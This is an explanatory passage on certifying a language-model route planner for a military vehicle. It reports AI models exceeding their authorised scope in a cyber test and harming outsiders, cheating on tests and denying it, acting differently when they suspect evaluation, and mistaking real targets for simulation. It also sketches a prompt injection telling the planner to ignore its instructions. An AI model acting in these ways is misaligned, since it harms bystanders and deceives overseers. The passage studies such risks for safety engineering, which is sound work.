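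Small changes also matter more in text than in images. A slightly darker picture usually still shows the same person, but changing one word can reverse an order, as in "avoid the market until noon" and "avoid the market after noon". A correct answer to the first is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer the second correctly.

The text can contain commands that nobody on the team wrote. Suppose an officer pastes a villager's message into an order, and the message includes a line telling the planner to ignore its instructions and send the vehicle elsewhere. The planner may follow that line. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the system model, the `order` port looks like an ordinary data input, but anyone whose words reach it may be able to instruct the planner.

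### Abilities nobody listed

Hazard analysis usually starts from what a part is supposed to do. The person detector can only output yes or no, so engineers can list its possible mistakes in a few lines. A language model with access to a computer can write programs, search files and send messages.

In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

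An engineer who entered "retrieve the protected data" as the function would have had little reason to list harm to outsiders as a hazard. The task was a cyberattack by design, so nine in 43 does not estimate how often a route planner would misbehave. The permissions are more relevant to the planner. "Internet access" is a single entry in the permissions field, but it allows more actions than anyone could list.

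The engineers cannot fill the gap by asking the model what it would do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper also found similar results in models from other companies.

### Training data and instructions

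Under the European aviation regulator's learning assurance, developers check that the training data cover the stated conditions. The planner's engineers cannot do this, because suppliers of the leading models do not publish their training data. Even if they did, nobody could compare trillions of words with the orders that one army unit might write. The secrecy also weakens the team's own tests. If the testers take sample orders from a published manual, the answers may have been in the model's training data.

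The engineers do know the planner's instructions, which they write and send to the model with every order. They also choose its tools, such as a program that looks up distances on the map. Changing either can alter the planner's behaviour even if its weights stay the same. For example, if deliveries keep arriving late and an engineer adds "deliver on time whenever possible" to the instructions, the planner may start sending the vehicle through the market.

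The `CurrentEvidence` constraint in the previous section would miss this, because it compares only the weights. The planner needs a broader one:

```
requirement def CurrentPlannerEvidence {
    subject planner : OrderPlanner;
    attribute testedRelease : String;
    attribute testedInstructions : String;
    attribute testedTools : String;
    require constraint { planner.release == testedRelease
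        and planner.instructions == testedInstructions
        and planner.tools == testedTools }
}
```

This treats adding a sentence to the instructions like retraining the model, which is inconvenient for a team that edits the instructions every day. It also depends on the supplier being honest about releases, because a vehicle can report a digital fingerprint of a weights file on its own computer but not of one on someone else's server. If the supplier changes the model but keeps the name "release 7", the constraint is still satisfied.

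### Control by the supplier

The supplier also decides which tasks the model will not perform, and in 2026 this led to a court case between Anthropic and the Department of War. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused to relax these terms, the department excluded Claude from its supply chain as a security risk. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

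The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The law covers the risk that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that this requires no bad motive and looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry association. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

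In August a federal judge in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider.

The engineering problem is the same whichever court is right. According to the appeals court, restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Engineers could list the specific restrictions, such as the one on making chemical weapons, in a system model. Others come from training Claude to follow a written "constitution" of broad principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. An engineer cannot work out from such principles whether the planner would refuse to route mortar shells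 through a village. Although a refusal might be right, the outpost would still be without a delivery, and the entry has no figure for how often that will happen.

Contract terms are easier to represent because engineers can read them and enter them as limits on use, but the court describes a dispute over whether the terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government could simply stop doing business with the company if it did not trust the model.

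The vehicle's engineers can also change suppliers, but they would then have a new planner and need a new set of tests. The same problem arises with any company that can alter or restrict a model after delivery, whatever its motives. The maker of a brake pump cannot alter or restrict a pump that is already in the vehicle.

### Tests that the model recognises as tests

When engineers test a component, they assume that it will behave the same way in service. A language model may not, because unlike a person detector, it can sometimes distinguish tests from service, for instance by the tidier orders used in tests.

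AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96 per cent of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect of this awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that the auditors used tools that read the model's internal state, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives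 almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Test results could be much weaker evidence of how the planner behaves in service if it is more careful when it suspects a test. Suppose it handles 3,000 test orders without choosing a dangerous route. If it behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, all 3,000 orders count, and the earlier rule of 3/*p* gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 order in 1,000. If it took 96 per cent of the orders for tests and was more careful with those, only the other 120 show how it behaves in service, and they can only support a limit of 1 in 40. The testers cannot tell which figure applies without the measurement that cheema calls for.

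A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in AISI's July incident, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the real people it was targeting were part of the simulation. A planner that mistook a real order for an exercise might send the vehicle through a village, assuming that nobody lives there.

A model can also get a high score by cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. If the vehicle's testers left the expected routes on a computer that the planner could search, a perfect score might mean only that the planner had found those routes.

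Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying genuine orders, including their spelling mistakes. They can also run the planner alongside the human planners for a few months without using its routes, similar to the "shadow operations" that EASA is considering for aircraft.

### What the guidance covers

Aviation regulators have started to mention language models, but they have not explained how to approve one. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard covers only supervised learning. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA's 2025 proposal also covers unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, but not generative AI.

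EASA's latest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, apparently goes further. According to mefby, it covers large language models and leaves room for off-the-shelf ones, subject to careful evaluation and strict limits on the criticality of their function. EASA's announcement of the paper does not mention language models, and in September EASA was still listing them among the emerging technologies for discussion at a conference.

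mefby also reports that EASA limits its scope to systems built for specific jobs, and considers artificial general intelligence beyond what anyone can currently certify. A language model that only plans routes would presumably count as a system for a specific job, even though the same model could write a novel.

The UN's rules for driverless vehicles are technology-neutral, so they cover a driving system built on a language model but make no special provision for it. A carmaker that buys a pretrained model can apply ISO/PAS 8800's rule on tracing data requirements only to the data it adds itself.

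In defence, MITRE's proposed SysML label includes "language model" as an example of a model type, so testers could at least use the label to find the planner in a large system model. Lugo and Davis wanted Pentagon programmes to record the data and weights behind each release, but a programme office could not record them for a model that runs on a supplier's servers.

### Uses so far

Road vehicles provide the clearest technical examples. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental driving model that Waymo's researchers built on Google's Gemini. The model takes camera images and written directions and outputs the car's path as text. The researchers acknowledged that it could process only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

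Waymo's later blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network combines sensor data for quick reactions and a vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. The vision-language model is easier to describe than the order planner because its inputs come from the car's surroundings and Waymo controls its training on driving data.

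Cockpit assistants are at an earlier stage. The agenda for an EASA event lists two European research projects on digital assistants: DARWIN, presented by Honeywell, and JARVIS, presented by Collins. The agenda doesn't show whether either uses a language model. EASA expects near-term uses of AI in aviation to be "incremental rather than dramatic", with systems that support people's decisions.

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported that Claude was in use in the conflict with Iran. Neither source describes what Claude did, so we can't judge from them how reliable it was.

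Two planning tools are closer to the vehicle's planner. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory gave a language model a written mission and a description of the terrain. The model proposed plans for a battle in a modified video game, and a commander could ask for changes in ordinary language. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI to develop Thunderforge, a system of AI agents that helps military staff draft plans and test them in war games. With both tools, a person can reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it.

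### Restricting the model to one function

The simplest answer to all these gaps is that the vehicle does not need most of what the model can do. Changing the interface restricts the model much more strongly than an instruction to "only plan routes", which the model may not follow.

Suppose the engineers approve 12 routes and the vehicle accepts only a whole number from the planner, 1 to 12 to choose a route or 0 to ask the officer. The model may still be able to write malicious programs, but the vehicle cannot receive one. The engineers can drive all 12 routes in advance and describe the planner with a confusion matrix, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft.

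This restriction largely solves the problem of unlisted abilities if the model has no other tools. But the order is still open-ended, and a wrong number can still send the vehicle through a crowded market. The restriction also removes much of the reason for using a language model. For example, an order to collect two injured soldiers on the way back may not fit any of the 12 routes.

### Checking every output

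Engineers could instead let the planner propose any route and check it before the vehicle leaves. EASA gives this idea some support, since it writes that AI tools may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. (It is referring to tools that aviation organisations use, not to equipment that flies the aircraft.)

A conventional program can do part of the check:

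```
requirement def RouteIsPermitted {
    subject checker : RouteChecker;
    require constraint { checker.releasesRoute implies
        (checker.allRoadsApproved and checker.length <= 12 [km]) }
}
```

Engineers can verify an independent route-checking program without knowing anything about the planner's training data, and the verification remains valid if the supplier changes the model. It also doesn't matter whether the planner can detect that it is being tested, because the program checks every route, in tests and in real use. Independent checking is the best of the replies for dangers that engineers can define on a map, such as a minefield or a weak bridge.

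But a permitted route can still be the wrong one. If the order is to avoid the market until noon, and the planner sends the vehicle there at eleven on approved roads, the checker will release the route. To catch the mistake, it would have to interpret the order. A monitor for the person detector has the same problem.

The officer who wrote the order could compare it with the route on a map. Suppose the planner misreads 1 order in 50 and the officer catches nine in ten of these mistakes. The officer would then miss a wrong route in 1 order in 500, and the chance of missing at least one in the month's 120 runs would be about 21 per cent. The officer may also become less careful after weeks of correct routes. EASA warns that people may trust AI outputs too much, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

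A second language model could do the checking instead of a person, who might get bored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that using one model to monitor another is now common, but that some properties this monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected. Two models that learned from similar text may also misread an ambiguous order in the same way, so engineers would have to measure how often the models fail together before multiplying their error rates.

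### Distilling the model into a smaller one

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one. The vehicle's engineers could collect 50,000 realistic orders, have the language model propose a route for each, correct the mistakes they find, and train a small network on the results. They would then own the data and the weights, and could run the network on the vehicle's computer. Waymo similarly uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that can run in a car.

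Of the four replies, using a small network that outputs only routes fills in the most fields. Its training data and version are known, the supplier can no longer change or withdraw it, and it is much less likely than a general-purpose model to recognise that it is being tested. It also resembles the fixed models trained on labelled examples that the draft aviation standard covers.

The remaining problem is the quality of the examples. VCAS imitates a table of correct answers, so its developers could list every entry where it was wrong. The language model's routes contain an unknown number of mistakes, and the small network will learn many of them. The engineers can estimate that number by sampling. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen routes after corrections and find no mistakes, the rule of 3/*p* again gives a limit of 1 faulty route in 1,000.

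That figure applies only to orders like the 50,000 they collected. A small network is likely to do worse than the original on unusual orders, where the large model's broad knowledge was most useful. The supplier's terms may also forbid customers from training other models on its outputs.

### Borrowing safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers and researchers have begun to write safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI. These safety cases start from the possibility that a component has dangerous abilities nobody asked for, which is the problem a system model handles worst. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). The table applies them to the planner.

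| Argument | General claim | For the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | It has no access to the brakes, weapons or network |
| Control | Outside measures would prevent one | The route checker and the emergency brake stop dangerous routes |
| Trustworthiness | The AI would behave well even though it could cause harm | It follows the officer's intent in unfamiliar situations |
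| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | Another AI system has reviewed the planner and approved it |

The first two are useful to the vehicle's engineers because they are claims about permissions and safeguards, which the engineers can link to parts of the system model and test by assuming the worst about the planner. For instance, testers could replace the planner with a program written to request the most dangerous route it can find, and check whether the vehicle ever follows it. The result would not depend on whether a language model detected that it was being tested.

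The other two arguments depend on evidence that is much harder to get. A model's awareness of testing can spoil tests of trustworthiness in particular. Deference moves the problem to another AI system, whose own entry would have the same blanks. A model's belief that a simulation was not real is a poor excuse for misbehaving in it, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

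Frontier safety cases also set a different standard, because they are mainly about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. A planner that sent the water to the wrong outpost once a week could pass all four arguments. The vehicle's engineers would still need an error rate for ordinary orders, which a supplier's safety case cannot provide because the supplier does not know the vehicle's instructions, map and tools. The engineers have to write that part of the safety case themselves and review it after every new release, which they can do only if the supplier tells them about the release.
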